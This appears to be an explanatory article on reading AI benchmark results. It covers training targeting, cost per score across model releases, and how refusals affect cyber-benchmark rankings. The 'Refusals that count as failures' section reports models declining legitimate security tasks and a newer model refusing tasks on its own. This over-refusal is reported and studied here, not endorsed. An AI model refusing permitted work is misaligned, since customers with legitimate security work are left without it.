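A developer's account of its training can be better evidence of where a gain came from than the pattern of scores. OpenAI says it trained Astra to produce clearer slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow professional conventions. This establishes that OpenAI targeted such work, but not how much of the gain on GDPval v2 came from that training. Kan and colleagues blame the model's unpleasant manner on very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor fine-tuning data, but offer no direct evidence.

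Epoch AI suggests testing for generalisation with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. If Astra's gains appeared there too, targeting would be a less likely explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for the model.

### Refusals that count as failures

Some losses come from a model declining to try. Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* lists results for seven models on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which works out as the plain average of three tests. Five of them show the problem, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 marked as having declined some tasks:

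| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E | Cyber Index | Average without CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 68% | 27% | 74% | 56 | 47.5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 | 33.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 | 42.5 |

Without the third test, GPT-6 Astra moves from sixth of the seven to first, and Mistral Large 4 falls from joint fourth to last. Mistral's claim to the highest CyberGym-E2E score of any model therefore depends partly on which models would attempt the test.

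A fairer report would give the shares of tasks solved, failed and declined. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and declines 60. Its score is 20%, or 50% of the tasks it attempted. The second figure may be misleading too, because the declined tasks could be harder or easier than the rest. The results show only that the model would have solved between 20 and 80 tasks if it had attempted all 100. If a model declines nearly everything, the range is almost 0 to 100%, and we learn almost nothing about its ability.

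For a customer with legitimate security work, a refusal is still a failure. Kan and colleagues accept both views and publish both rankings. They also found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker safety filters than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself refuses tasks the old filters blocked. A tester who switched off the filters on both models could therefore conclude that the newer one had lost an ability, when only the source of the refusal had changed.

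### The same score for less money

A release can also reduce cost while the score barely changes. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness for about $18,800. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the same harness for $4,100, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. The cost fell by a factor of 4.6, which a chart of scores would not show.

Lower prices explain part of this. Astra's steepest price cut, 60%, was on cached input, which is text the model processed in an earlier request. Even if the whole bill had been for cached input, the cut would have reduced it only to about $7,500. The rest of the reduction must come from using fewer tokens or reusing more cached ones.

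In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, a rough guide to the trend, the cost of a given score fell threefold in eight months. At that rate, a 4.6-fold fall would take about eleven months, but this one took eleven weeks. By that standard it is a step change in cost, though the test was different and a price cut contributed. The result also depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, while the cost fell only from $26,100 to $24,200.

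On GDPval v2, Astra's score rose and its output shrank by 22%. With the 20% price cut, the output for the same work costs 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.62 times as much, a saving of 38%. Much of Sol's saving on the Intelligence Index came before GPT-6.2. By late September, GPT-6.1 Sol already scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra at $0.72 a task against $3.26, or 22% of the cost. GPT-6.2 Sol then matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of its cost.

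Cost per attempt can still mislead when success rates differ. HK01 reports that OpenAI advises developers who switch models to keep the reasoning effort the same and compare the total cost of each successful task. A model that costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2.00 per success. One that costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $2.40 per success, and its user also has to find and discard three failures for every success.
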